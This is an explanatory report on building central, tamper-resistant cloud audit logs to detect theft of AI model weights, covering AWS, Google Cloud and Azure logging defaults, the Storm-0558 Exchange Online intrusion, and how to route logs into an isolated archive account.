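# Tamper-resistant central audit logs for AI training in the cloud

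## What does a cloud audit log record, and what does it leave out?

An audit log is a record of who did what to which resource, when, from where, and whether it succeeded. Cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage over the internet, write these logs for their customers, who use them after a security incident to work out what an intruder touched. The logs are particularly important to companies that train AI models on rented machines. Training produces weights, the numbers a model learns, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Copying them leaves the original in place, so a log entry may be the only trace of a theft.

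An audit log is more useful to an investigator if it is central and tamper-resistant. A central log holds the whole company's records in one place, usually a separate log archive account. In a tamper-resistant log, records are impossible or very hard to change or delete. Neither property helps if an action was never recorded, and the large public clouds usually don't record reads of stored files unless the customer changes a setting.

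On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a training environment sits inside one or more accounts. An account is a container for cloud resources with its own administrators, permissions and bill. The lab uses the training account to rent machines with AI chips and to store files in S3, Amazon's storage service, which arranges files ("objects") in buckets. During a run, which may last weeks, the machines periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training after a crash. A large checkpoint spans many files. Evaluation jobs, further training runs and the servers that answer users all routinely read those files later, so a theft can look like another legitimate read.

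People and programs usually access the files through a role, which AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* defines as an object that carries permissions. Anyone who assumes the role receives a session with those permissions, along with temporary credentials for signing requests.

### One record, field by field

CloudTrail is the AWS service that writes audit logs. Here is a simplified, invented record of a program reading one file of a checkpoint:

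```
eventTime            2026-11-20T03:14:07Z
eventSource          s3.amazonaws.com
eventName            GetObject
readOnly             true
userIdentity         type: AssumedRole
                     role: TrainingRole
                     session name: run-0412
                     session created: 2026-11-20T01:02:55Z
                     mfaAuthenticated: false
sourceIPAddress      203.0.113.64
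requestParameters    bucket: lab-checkpoints
                     key: run-0412/step-90000/part-07
additionalEventData  bytesTransferredOut: 5368709120
errorCode            (absent)
```

**Identity.** The type "AssumedRole" means that the request carried temporary credentials from a role. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the field also shows which role issued the session, the session's name and when the credentials were created. This is good evidence that something signed the request with TrainingRole's credentials, but much weaker evidence of who did, because a thief who steals the credentials from a training machine produces the same entry as the job they belong to. The multi-factor flag is true only if a root or IAM user (a named login within the account) also authenticated with a second device, so "false" is normal for an automated job and carries little information.

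A CloudTrail record identifies the action and the resource. For GetObject, the request that reads one stored object, the request parameters give the bucket and the object's name. If someone had copied a model's weights to an object named "tmp/test.bin", a later download would appear under that name, and an investigator would need the record of the copying to connect the download to the weights. The record does not include any of the file's contents. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* specifies that the response field is null for read-only actions, and that CloudTrail omits request parameters if they exceed 100 kilobytes.

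The number of bytes transferred matters for model weights because it distinguishes a partial read of a file from a full download, but it is one of the less reliable fields. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists bytes transferred among the things that data events do not capture, but adds that the figure may be available for some operations, including GetObject. For uploads, the incoming byte count is recorded as zero.

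The **source address** is the network address from which the request reached AWS. It does not locate a person, because machines behind one gateway share an address, and an intruder working from inside a training machine will show that machine's address. When one AWS service calls another, the field holds a service name or an internal label instead of an address. The user agent field describes the client software, but the client supplies that text and can set it to anything.

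**Time.** The timestamp records when AWS completed the request, in UTC, according to the clock of the AWS host that handled it. An intruder therefore can't change it by resetting the clock on a customer's machine. The timestamp doesn't show when the intruder obtained the credentials, which may have been weeks earlier.

An error code such as AccessDenied shows that someone attempted an action and failed. A missing error code usually means success, but AWS notes that some services report errors in the response field instead, so searching only for error codes will miss some failures.

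When one account uses a resource that another account owns, CloudTrail can deliver a record of the action to both accounts, with a shared identifier that lets an investigator match the two records. A lab that keeps checkpoints in one account and runs jobs in another may therefore have two records of the same action.

### Management events and data events

The record above exists only if the lab configured CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, to keep it. In AWS, management events record actions that change or inspect the configuration of cloud resources, such as creating a bucket or listing the machines in an account. Data events record actions on the contents of a resource, such as reading one stored file. The split is based more on volume than on importance. AWS's *Logging data events* describes data events as often high-volume, and CloudTrail does not log them by default. The customer must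 add each type of resource to the log, at extra charge.

Every account gets Event history, a searchable list of the past 90 days of management events in each Region (a Region is one of Amazon's geographic groups of data centres). AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes it as immutable and unaffected by changes customers make to their other logging. To keep events for more than 90 days, or to record data events, the customer must set up either a trail, which delivers records to a bucket, or an event data store, Amazon's searchable alternative.

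Suppose a lab never turned on data events, and on a Friday night somebody assumes TrainingRole and downloads all forty files of a finished checkpoint. On Monday, Event history contains the AssumeRole call that opened the session and any recent change to the bucket's permissions, but none of the forty reads. Turning on data events on Monday will record reads from then on, but it won't recover Friday's. The empty search result also isn't evidence that nobody downloaded the weights, because the search would return nothing in either case.

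A trail set to log only some events can fail in the same way. AWS gives the example of a trail that logs only writes to objects under the prefix "my-images" in one bucket.

- A user deletes an image under that prefix, and the trail logs it.
- Another user deletes a file under "my-videos". The trail does not log it, because the prefix does not match.
- A user reads an image under "my-images" with GetObject. The trail does not log that either, because a read is not a write.

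For weights, write-only logging has its priorities backwards. It would catch somebody destroying a checkpoint and miss somebody copying it.

The ownership rules mostly help the lab. If its trail covers a bucket it owns, the trail also logs reads by outside accounts. In another of Amazon's examples, a user named Mary reads an object in someone else's bucket. Mary and the owner each receive a record, but Bob, who only has access to the bucket, does not. If a lab keeps checkpoints in a partner's bucket, however, its own trail will show only what its own account did there, and it depends on the partner's logging for records of everyone else's reads.

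Some gaps remain even with data events turned on. According to AWS, only S3's separate server access logs record authentication failures and automatic lifecycle changes, such as the scheduled expiry of old files. AWS delivers those logs on a best-effort basis, mostly within a few hours, and does not guarantee that they are complete. The larger gap is on the training machines. CloudTrail logs requests to cloud services, so it does not record a program reading a checkpoint that the machine has already loaded into memory or onto its own disk.

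### Defaults on the three large clouds

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure make a similar distinction between configuration and contents, but they use different names and keep logs for quite different periods by default. The table is based on the providers' current documentation: the AWS pages already named, Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* and *Logging quotas and usage limits*, and Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*.

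| Cloud | On by default | Off until the customer enables it | Length of default history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events | Data events, including reads of S3 objects; network activity events | 90 days, per Region |
| Google Cloud | Admin Activity, System Event and Policy Denied logs; Data Access logs for BigQuery only | Data Access logs for other services, including reads of stored files | 400 days for Admin Activity and System Event; 30 days for Policy Denied and Data Access |
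| Microsoft Azure | Activity log, mostly changes to resources | Resource logs, including reads of stored files | 90 days for the activity log; none for resource logs until the customer picks a destination |

On all three clouds, a lab that keeps the default settings has no record of anyone reading a checkpoint from ordinary file storage. The one exception on Google Cloud is BigQuery, an analytics database that is unlikely to hold model weights.

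The clouds differ more in how they log an intruder's reconnaissance. CloudTrail records requests that inspect settings as management events, so its default history includes an intruder's requests to list the resources in an account. Google logs configuration reads under Data Access, which is off by default. Azure's activity log does not typically capture reads at all. An investigator therefore starts with better evidence of reconnaissance on AWS, though Google Cloud keeps a longer record of changes.

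Turning on the missing logs also works slightly differently on each cloud. On Azure, the customer creates a diagnostic setting that specifies which categories of log to collect and where to send them. Microsoft lists separate categories for reads, writes and deletions in Blob Storage, Azure's counterpart to S3, so a customer can make the same mistake of logging only writes. On Google Cloud, even after a lab enables Data Access logs, resources that anyone on the internet or anyone with a Google login can read generate no audit logs. Google Cloud says this protects the identities of end users. If an employee accidentally made a checkpoint bucket public, the Admin Activity log should show the change in permissions, but no audit log would show who downloaded the files.

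### Delivery delay

Audit records arrive with a delay. CloudTrail publishes files of records about every five minutes, and AWS says a record typically arrives an average of about five minutes after the request, but does not guarantee this. The security company Tracebit measured the delay and found that guidance accurate. Microsoft says entries in Azure's activity log usually become available within 3 to 20 minutes. Google's overview of its audit logs gives no comparable figure.

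A five-minute delay matters little for an investigation, but it can be long enough to steal a model. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer 375 gigabytes in that time, enough for a model of about 187 billion weights at two bytes each. A lab that relies on CloudTrail files to raise an alarm may therefore learn of a download only after it has finished, at least for models up to that size.

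Delay also complicates searching. Finding no records from the past 15 minutes is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because records may not have arrived yet. CloudTrail stores its files in folders by date, and a record from just before midnight UTC can land in the next day's folder, so AWS advises investigators to check both days. If a trail's bucket becomes unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver for 30 days, so missing records may still arrive. Late records can carry an addendum that says whether the reason was a delivery delay, a correction to an earlier record, or an outage in the service that should have reported the event.

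### Why shared roles weaken attribution

When a session uses a role, CloudTrail omits the top-level user name and records the role's name as the session issuer. If thirty researchers and several hundred nightly jobs all use TrainingRole, any of them could have made a read logged at 03:14, as could anyone who stole credentials from one of them.

An investigator can often learn more by tracing the session back to its start. An earlier AssumeRole record shows which identity requested the session, and the ID of the temporary access key can link the two records, though AWS warns that this ID may be missing or blank. The caller also chooses a session name, which helps if it is specific to the job but not if a script names every session "training". Tracing is more limited when the role belongs to a machine. An AWS service assumes the role on the machine's behalf, and any program on the machine that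 can fetch the credentials can use them, so the log can identify the machine but not the program.

Amazon's remedy is source identity, a string that the person or program supplies when assuming a role. Administrators can require it and restrict its value, for instance by letting the user DevUser assume a role only under the name "DevUser". Once set, the value cannot change. It appears in the records of the session's later actions and persists if the session assumes a second role. Without it, the original caller is hard to trace through a chain of intermediate sessions.

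AWS acknowledges that source identity has limits. AWS does not control the value, so the lab has to control who or what supplies it. CloudTrail does not capture it when an AWS service acts on behalf of an employee who signed in through the company's own directory. Users also cannot use the web console to switch to a role that requires it, which gives busy teams a reason to leave the requirement off. If a thief signs in with an employee's stolen login, the records will show that employee's name.

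On Azure the problem can be worse, depending on how a program logs in. Blob Storage accepts shared keys, which give access to a whole storage account, and shared access signature (SAS) tokens, which grant limited access to whoever holds them. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* states that neither method provides a way to audit individual identities. The log does hold a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the SAS token's signature, so a lab that issued a separate token to each job and kept a list could match logged requests to jobs. Without such a list, the lab has only the network address and the user agent as clues. Microsoft recommends blocking both methods and using Entra ID, its identity service, which puts an identifier for the caller in the log.

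## Why did catching Storm-0558 depend on a premium log tier?

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read the email of senior American officials in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The US State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access. Few, if any, of the other victims had that log, and Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion.

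The fullest public account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board in 2022 to review major cyber incidents, with members from government agencies and private companies. The Board found that the intrusion affected 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

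### A stolen key and forged tokens

When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user and is digitally signed with a secret key. The mail service opens the mailbox if the signature is valid, so anyone who holds the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key still worked in 2023, although Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. It also had no automatic alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.

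The key should also have opened only consumer mailboxes. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys at a common address. Its software libraries checked that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system began using the common address in 2022, and its developers wrongly assumed that the libraries did both checks. With the old key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

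Microsoft initially assumed that Storm-0558 had used stolen credentials or compromised devices. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent two days collecting victims' devices, and suspicion fell mainly on iPhones and iPads. The devices were not involved, and on June 26 Microsoft worked out that the tokens had never come from its identity system.

### The record and the rule

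Exchange Online writes a MailItemsAccessed record, the email counterpart of a data event, when a mail program opens or downloads messages. The record includes the mailbox, the user, the network address and an identifier for the application. The *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that if a program opens messages individually, the record identifies each one. If a program such as desktop Outlook copies a whole folder, the record identifies only the folder, and an investigator has to assume that the intruder has everything in it.

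A forged token made the intruder look like a valid user, so the user name in the record did not help identify the intrusion. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) describes how the affected agency instead saw MailItemsAccessed records with an application identifier that did not normally appear in its mailboxes. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log or event that would have caught the activity.

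The State Department detected Storm-0558 with an alert rule it had written itself. Its security team had drawn on three years of experience with odd mailbox access to list the applications that accessed the department's mailboxes, work out what each one normally did, and write alerts for departures from that baseline. The team spotted anomalies on June 15, 2023, and one of these rules, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the alert as moderate but still investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday it had established that the intruders had accessed six of the department's accounts.

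A customer with the same premium licence but without the rule would have had the evidence in its log and received no alert. The Board heard that few organizations analysed their MailItemsAccessed data in detail, because there were so many records, and that smaller organizations would struggle to do so.

In a test, CISA imitated the group's method of extracting email and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed records. CISA didn't have the stolen key, so it could not reproduce the forgery, but later analysis of the group's tools confirmed that the rest of the imitation was accurate. The alert was easier to avoid than the records, because it depended on the intruders using an application that the department did not expect to see.

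### The victims without the record

Before the intrusion, Microsoft sold MailItemsAccessed as part of Purview Audit (Premium), which came with its G5 licence for government and E5 licence for companies. The Board describes two cases in which victims lacked it.

On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim. Microsoft first reported that the group had taken Commerce data on June 21, but audit logs it provided later showed that the first access was on June 6. Commerce asked for the logs to assess the damage itself. Microsoft switched on premium logging, but this recorded only new activity, and Microsoft had never collected the earlier records for a customer without the licence. Commerce received only parts of its general audit log and a list of network addresses to search for, and the Board found that these gaps kept Commerce from assessing the incident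 completely. A lab that turns on data events only after a theft will also lack the earlier records.

The British victims also lacked premium logging. The NCSC therefore had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims about earlier activity in their accounts.

Microsoft could identify victims that could not have identified themselves. After it revoked the key on June 24, its own systems should no longer have been signing anything with it, so any further signature had to come from the intruders. CISA adds that Microsoft found the victims by searching MailItemsAccessed records for unexpected application identifiers. This seems to conflict with the Board's finding that Microsoft had no such records for Commerce. Microsoft told Commerce that its internal teams had additional logging that customers could not see, which may partly explain the discrepancy. A victim without the licence still had to rely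 on Microsoft's account for much of what had happened in its own mailboxes.

Customers who had heard nothing from Microsoft faced a similar problem if they wanted to check for themselves, because Microsoft's account of the key theft implied searching logs from April 2021 to June 2023. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that only premium customers who had configured their logs correctly before April 2021, or had been exporting them since then, could search the whole period. He estimated that customers on the cheaper E3 licence could search back only to June 2023, and E5 customers only to September 2022.

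### Microsoft could not trace the theft of the key

A premium licence would not have shown how the group obtained the key, because any evidence of that would have been in Microsoft's own internal logs. A log may hold the only trace of someone copying a signing key, and the same is true of model weights.

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the signing key. A signing system crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, a snapshot of its memory, accidentally included the key. Staff moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft conceded that, because of its log retention policies, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration".

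Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public explanation until March 12, 2024. In the correction, Microsoft kept its broader hypothesis that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the group then reached it through the engineer's account. The Board was more sceptical, noting that Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft and still did not know how or when it had happened. Microsoft had no direct evidence linking the 2021 break-in to the key. CISA's playbook says that the group obtained the key late in 2021, but it offers no evidence for the date, and the Board's finding is better supported. As of June 2026, Microsoft had not updated its page again.

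Log retention clearly played a part, but it is difficult to say how large. If Microsoft had kept the 2021 logs, it could have checked whether the engineer's account copied files out of the debugging environment. But a record of someone copying a crash dump would not have shown that the key was inside it, and Microsoft only suspects that the theft took place in that environment. *Storm-0558 Update*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, called the retention limits understandable for activity that may have stretched over two years, but noted that because of them Microsoft could account for only part of what the group did.

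Short log retention also made it unclear when the email theft began. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, 2023, about a month before the State Department's report. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the published dates reflected the standard 30-day log retention.

The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and the systems around them, analyse those logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is in use plus at least two years. For the 2016 key, which Microsoft invalidated in June 2023, that would have meant keeping nine years of records, until at least June 2025. The Board suggested that ten years or more might be appropriate for some high-value logs.

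### Microsoft moved the record to the standard tier

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023. About a week later, it announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no additional cost. It also doubled standard log retention from 90 to 180 days. The intrusion was probably not the only reason for these changes, because Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said in the announcement that her agency had been working with Microsoft on the matter for over a year.

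The longer retention came first. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Audit*, scheduled it for October 2023 and left premium retention at one year. The new records took longer. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security architect, Nathan McNulty, who expected standard customers to wait until September 2024 for MailItemsAccessed. But US federal agencies got the records in February 2024, commercial customers had access by May, and Microsoft completed the rollout in June, almost exactly a year after the State Department's alert.

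Administrators who had customized a mailbox's audit settings still had to reset them or add the new records by hand, according to a notice from Microsoft (2024). As of January 2025, several small-business licences included audit logging but left it off by default. Records of what users type into the search bar, which can reveal what an intruder was looking for, also stayed off until an administrator enabled them. Enabling these records for mailbox owners removes their audit settings from the defaults that Microsoft manages, so any record types Microsoft adds later will not switch on automatically.

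CISA wrote its playbook to help federal agencies use the new logs, and released it to the public in January 2025. It explains how to check that records are arriving and search them for signs of an intrusion, but leaves each organization to choose its own alert thresholds. It also explains that if a mailbox generates more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online can stop writing them for that mailbox for the next 24 hours. Because Microsoft says this affects fewer than one percent of mailboxes, the playbook treats the pause as a possible sign of misuse. A field in the record marks the pause, so investigators would know about the gap but not which messages someone read during it.

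### Gaps since 2023

Giving more customers the records did not make them reliable. Several problems have come to light since the intrusion, and customers may well have missed others.

The most serious problem was a loss of data. Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* reported on a notice in which Microsoft admitted that a bug had disrupted log collection between September 2 and 19, 2024. Cybersecurity Dive traced the loss to Microsoft's internal monitoring agents and listed Entra, which handles logins, and Purview, which holds the audit log, among the affected products. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* reported that the disruption lasted until early October and that a faulty fix for another problem in the logging service had caused it. Microsoft resolved it by rolling back a change. The loss was partial,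 which is a problem for investigators because a log with some records missing can look complete.

Searches of the audit log have also been unreliable. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* warned that scripts for retrieving audit data might have returned only partial results since August 2023. Companies that used such scripts to copy records into their own archives could therefore have large gaps without knowing it. In May 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Explosion of Audit Events for Legacy SharePoint Online Authentication* judged that one of Microsoft's attempts to make searches more reliable had failed and that another had oddities of its own. The article also described a flood of unwanted records about an old login method; the flood seems to have stopped on May 8. It suggests that many of the problems may come from storing audit records in special mailboxes,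 a design that suited the smaller volumes of 2016.

Records can also arrive too late to be useful for detection. On May 29, 2026, a power problem at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States delayed records of Microsoft 365 logins. Abnormal Security scans those records for hijacked accounts. Its status notice, *Account Takeover* (2026), reported that no data had been lost, but the company's detection had to wait for the delayed records.

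OpenAI has had the same problem as Microsoft. In February 2026 it found that it had been dropping some audit records for its developer platform after a migration left out one setting (OpenAI, 2026). It learned of the gap from a customer. A separate fault had disrupted its monitoring, and it had no alert for a fall in the number of records. Such an alert is a fairly simple safeguard and would be useful on any log that a lab depends on.

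### Should security logs be free?

The Board said that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop." It called for a minimum standard under which all access to customers' business data, including access by the cloud provider itself, produces logs that customers can see. Providers would keep those logs for at least six months by default, at no additional charge. CISA goes slightly further, saying that technology companies should provide good audit logs without extra charge "or additional configuration".

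One argument for including security logs at no extra charge is that customers can't buy past records once they find out they need them. The Commerce Department got premium logging during the investigation, too late to show what the intruders had already done. Another is that a log can benefit many organizations besides the customer that pays for it. The State Department's premium licence and detection rule exposed a failure in Microsoft's systems and led to the discovery of 21 other victim organizations. Customers deciding whether to pay for premium logs have little reason to count that benefit, so they will tend to buy too few. It also looks bad for a provider to charge for evidence of its own security failures. SecurityWeek reported intense criticism of Microsoft's licensing on these grounds, and found it striking that Microsoft then turned out to lack its own logs of the theft of the signing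 key.

The main practical objection is that using free logs can still cost money. CISA's playbook warns that the expanded records could increase log volumes as much as tenfold. When agencies asked who would pay for the extra storage, they were told that neither CISA nor the White House budget office would. Microsoft's offer covers 180 days in its own system, so a customer that wants to keep records longer or search them alongside other logs may still face a substantial bill. Providers will presumably also recover some of the cost through their basic prices, so customers who never open the logs will help pay for them.

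Critics can also point out that most customers would not read the logs. The Board's own evidence supports this, since many organizations collected MailItemsAccessed without analysing it. If the State Department had been one of them, the intrusion could have gone on for longer. This is good reason to doubt that free logs alone will lead to many more detections, but it is a much weaker objection to having the logs for investigations. Commerce needed its records to exist on June 23, 2023, when Microsoft told it about the intrusion, even if nobody had been reading them before then. The case for including a basic record of access in every licence seems strong, and the case for including the tools and staff to analyse it is weaker. The Board drew a similar line, accepting that many customers would still need to buy additional analysis.

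A frontier AI lab can afford premium logs, so the price matters less to it than whether logging is on by default. The standard the Board proposed in March 2024 would cover reads of a lab's checkpoints if checkpoints count as business data, but the three large cloud providers still leave most logging of file reads off by default.

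## How do logs from every account reach one isolated archive?

Suppose a lab has turned on data events, and CloudTrail records someone reading a checkpoint. If the record goes to a bucket in the training account, an intruder who becomes an administrator there can delete it. The lab can avoid this by sending its records to a log archive account, a separate cloud account that only stores logs and that the people and workloads in the training account cannot administer. Akamai's *Protect logs in Object Storage*, a guide from another cloud provider, recommends the same arrangement and warns that anyone who can delete buckets, manage access keys or change bucket permissions can interfere with the delivery of audit logs.

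On AWS, a company can group its accounts into an organization. The management account has authority over the others, which AWS calls member accounts. The training account and the log archive account are both members. AWS recommends building the archive in roughly this order:

1. In the log archive account, create a bucket and allow CloudTrail to write to it.
2. In the same account and Region, create an encryption key.
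3. From the management account, create an organization trail, which is one logging configuration for every account, and point it at the bucket and the key.
4. Add service control policies, which are organization-wide deny rules, so that member accounts cannot stop the trail or delete the logs.

The management account can reverse most of this, so a lab should run no training there and let very few people sign in.

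### From the training account to the archive

CloudTrail creates the 03:14 record on AWS's own systems, where a training administrator has no log file to edit and no logging program to stop. The organization trail determines whether CloudTrail sends the record on to the archive.

When a lab creates an organization trail, AWS puts a copy of it in each member account. According to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*, users in those accounts who have CloudTrail permissions can see the trail and any delivery errors, but they cannot delete it, turn logging on or off, or change which events it records. A compromised training administrator therefore cannot switch off the logging. Ordinary trails, which belong to a single account, lack this protection.

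Only the management account and its delegated administrators can change the organization trail. According to AWS's *Organization delegated administrator*, an organization can have up to three delegates, each of which can create, update and delete organization trails. Delegation lets security staff run the trail without signing in to the management account. But any member account can be a delegate, and if a lab chose the training account, that account's administrators could delete the trail.

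CloudTrail next groups the record with others in a file and delivers the file to the training account's folder in the archive bucket. Delivery doesn't depend on the training administrator's permissions, because the bucket's policy grants write access to the CloudTrail service. An administrator of one account has no access to another unless the other account grants it, so an intruder in the training account can't read, overwrite or delete the file. AWS also advises adding a condition to the bucket policy that names the lab's own trail, which keeps other trails from delivering files to the bucket.

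CloudTrail encrypts the file with the key from the log archive account. The key has its own access policy, which allows CloudTrail to encrypt and lists the users who may decrypt. Only someone with authority over the key can change that list, and a training administrator does not have that authority.

The intruder can still do a lot of damage inside the training account, such as copying checkpoints or opening the checkpoint bucket to outsiders, but cannot remove the records of it from the archive. One remaining danger is that the account leaves the organization, because AWS then deletes the trail from that account and stops sending its events to the archive. The earlier logs stay in the archive. A lab should treat a training account leaving unexpectedly as an emergency.

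### Trails that exist but miss records

CloudTrail creates the trail in member accounts even if the bucket policy is wrong or the key policy does not let CloudTrail encrypt the logs. Those accounts would then show a trail with the right name, but the archive would receive nothing. Someone has to check the trail's status page to see these errors.

Regions can also cause gaps. Trails created in the web console cover all the Regions that each account has enabled, but a trail created from the command line may cover only one. Some Regions are off until an account opts in. If the lab bases its trail in one of these, accounts that have not enabled that Region send no logs, even for activity in other Regions.

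When an administrator picks individual buckets for data event logging, the console lists only those in the management account. The checkpoint bucket is in another account, so the administrator has to enter its identifier by hand. AWS's *Creating a trail for your organization in the console* also says that a new trail can take up to 24 hours to reach every account and Region. After that, the lab can read a harmless file in the checkpoint bucket and check whether the record of that read arrives, which tests more of the chain than the status page does.

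### Separation of duties

An intruder or a dishonest employee can do less damage if different people control the trail, the bucket and the key. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Duty | Who holds it | What the holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the trail | A few people in the management account or a delegated account | Stop logging, or narrow it, from now on |
| Own the bucket | Administrators of the log archive account | Block new deliveries; delete old files unless write-once storage prevents it |
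| Hold the key | The same administrators, or a separate security team | Make the logs unreadable and stop new deliveries |
| Read the logs | Investigators working from another account | Learn what the logs contain |

By default, only the management account has access to the trail's bucket, so the people who can stop the logging can also reach the existing logs. To separate these two powers, the lab has to choose a bucket in the log archive account, as AWS's guidance recommends.

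Records that the lab uses for alarms may also be stored outside the archive. CloudTrail can send a second copy to CloudWatch Logs, Amazon's log-monitoring service, but only in the account that configures the trail, which is either the management account or a delegated one. Losing this copy would weaken detection, but the archive would still have the evidence.

### Why reading a log should take two permissions

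S3 encrypts every new file by default with keys that Amazon manages. AWS's *Security OU*, a guide to the accounts that a security team runs, notes that with those keys, access depends only on storage permissions. If the lab uses its own key, a reader needs one permission to read the file and another to decrypt it.

Requiring a second permission, to use the key, helps because permissions often go wrong one at a time. An engineer might write a bucket policy that accidentally lets every account in the company read the archive. If the bucket policy were the only control, an intruder in the training account could then read the names of checkpoints, the roles that use them and the addresses they connect from, and could work out what investigators already know. The mistake exposes none of this when the key is also required, because the key's policy still lists only the investigators.

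Decryption requests can also help show who read the logs. CloudTrail records them as management events, so a lab can capture them without turning on data events for the archive bucket. A lab can lose these records by accident if it sets the trail to leave out events from Amazon's key service. That setting is tempting because encryption, decryption and similar requests typically make up more than 99% of the service's events.

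The second permission gives little protection against a compromised administrator of the log archive account. In AWS's recommended setup, the bucket and the key are both in that account, so one person may be able to grant both permissions. CloudTrail also accepts a key from a different account. An intruder would then have to compromise two accounts, but a second team could also cut off the logs by mistake. The extra account is probably worth it for a frontier lab if the lab has an alarm for failed deliveries.

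AWS also advises investigators not to use the log archive account. They can query the logs from a separate security account through Security Lake, an Amazon service that collects security logs in a common format. This keeps people who only need to search the logs away from the controls that could destroy them.

### Aggregated sinks on Google Cloud

Google Cloud keeps resources in projects, which serve much the same purpose as AWS accounts, and groups the projects into folders and an organization. Google Cloud's *Aggregated sinks overview* describes its counterpart to the organization trail, the aggregated sink. This is a rule, set on the organization or a folder, that sends matching log entries from all the projects below it to a central destination. People can change the sink if they have the Owner, Logging Admin or Logs Configuration Writer role at that level. Someone who administers only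 the training project does not have such a role there. The sink writes through its own service account (a login for software), which needs permission to write to the destination.

The destination can be a project in a different organization, which would put the archive out of reach of a compromised organization administrator. That administrator could still stop new records from arriving. In AWS, a trail can similarly deliver to a bucket in any account.

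Project administrators have more influence over Google's logs than member accounts have over an organization trail. If the organization turns on Data Access logs, which cover reads of stored files, a project cannot turn them off. But according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, a project can exempt users or service accounts from these logs. An intruder who could change the training project's permissions might therefore exempt the identity that reads the weights. The Admin Activity log, which nobody can disable, should record the change, so the lab should have an alert for any new exemption.

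Google's standard settings can also leave central storage incomplete. Google Cloud's *Route log entries* explains that each project has two built-in sinks. "_Required" stores Admin Activity logs, but only from its own project. "_Default" stores most other logs and excludes Admin Activity. If a lab sends all its logs to a central project and relies on these two sinks, that project stores the other projects' Data Access logs but none of their Admin Activity logs. To keep both, the lab has to add a sink or edit the "_Default" sink's filter.

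The lab also has to decide whether projects should keep local copies. An intercepting sink stops matching entries from reaching the projects' own sinks, except "_Required". This saves money and keeps an intruder in the training project from seeing the Data Access logs. A non-intercepting sink leaves the local copies in place, so investigators can compare them with the archive. Google suggests testing with a non-intercepting sink first. This is good advice because a faulty sink collects only the entries that arrive after someone fixes it. Google emails the designated contacts when a sink has a configuration error.

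Sinks that write to Cloud Storage, Google's file storage, run hourly, so a lab that archives its logs there will need a faster route for alarms.

### Diagnostic settings on Azure

Microsoft requires a diagnostic setting for each Azure resource the customer wants to monitor. A lab with hundreds of storage accounts would struggle to maintain these by hand, so Microsoft recommends Azure Policy, a service that applies company rules to resources. It can automatically create settings that send the logs to a central store.

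Microsoft's *Built-in policies for Azure Monitor* explains that the ready-made rules have an effect called DeployIfNotExists, which adds a default diagnostic setting to a resource that has none. This is weaker protection than an organization trail because the setting belongs to the resource, so a compromised administrator with full control of the checkpoint storage can probably change or delete it. Azure Policy may replace a missing setting, but a setting that records too little could satisfy the rule, depending on how the lab wrote it. The activity log should show the change, and the lab can set an alert for that.

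An administrator needs the Resource Policy Contributor role or an equivalent to assign these rules, according to Microsoft's *Create diagnostic settings at scale by using custom Azure policies*. Each rule makes its changes through a managed identity, a login that Azure runs for the customer, which needs permission to create diagnostic settings. A lab can deny the training team access to both the role and the identity.

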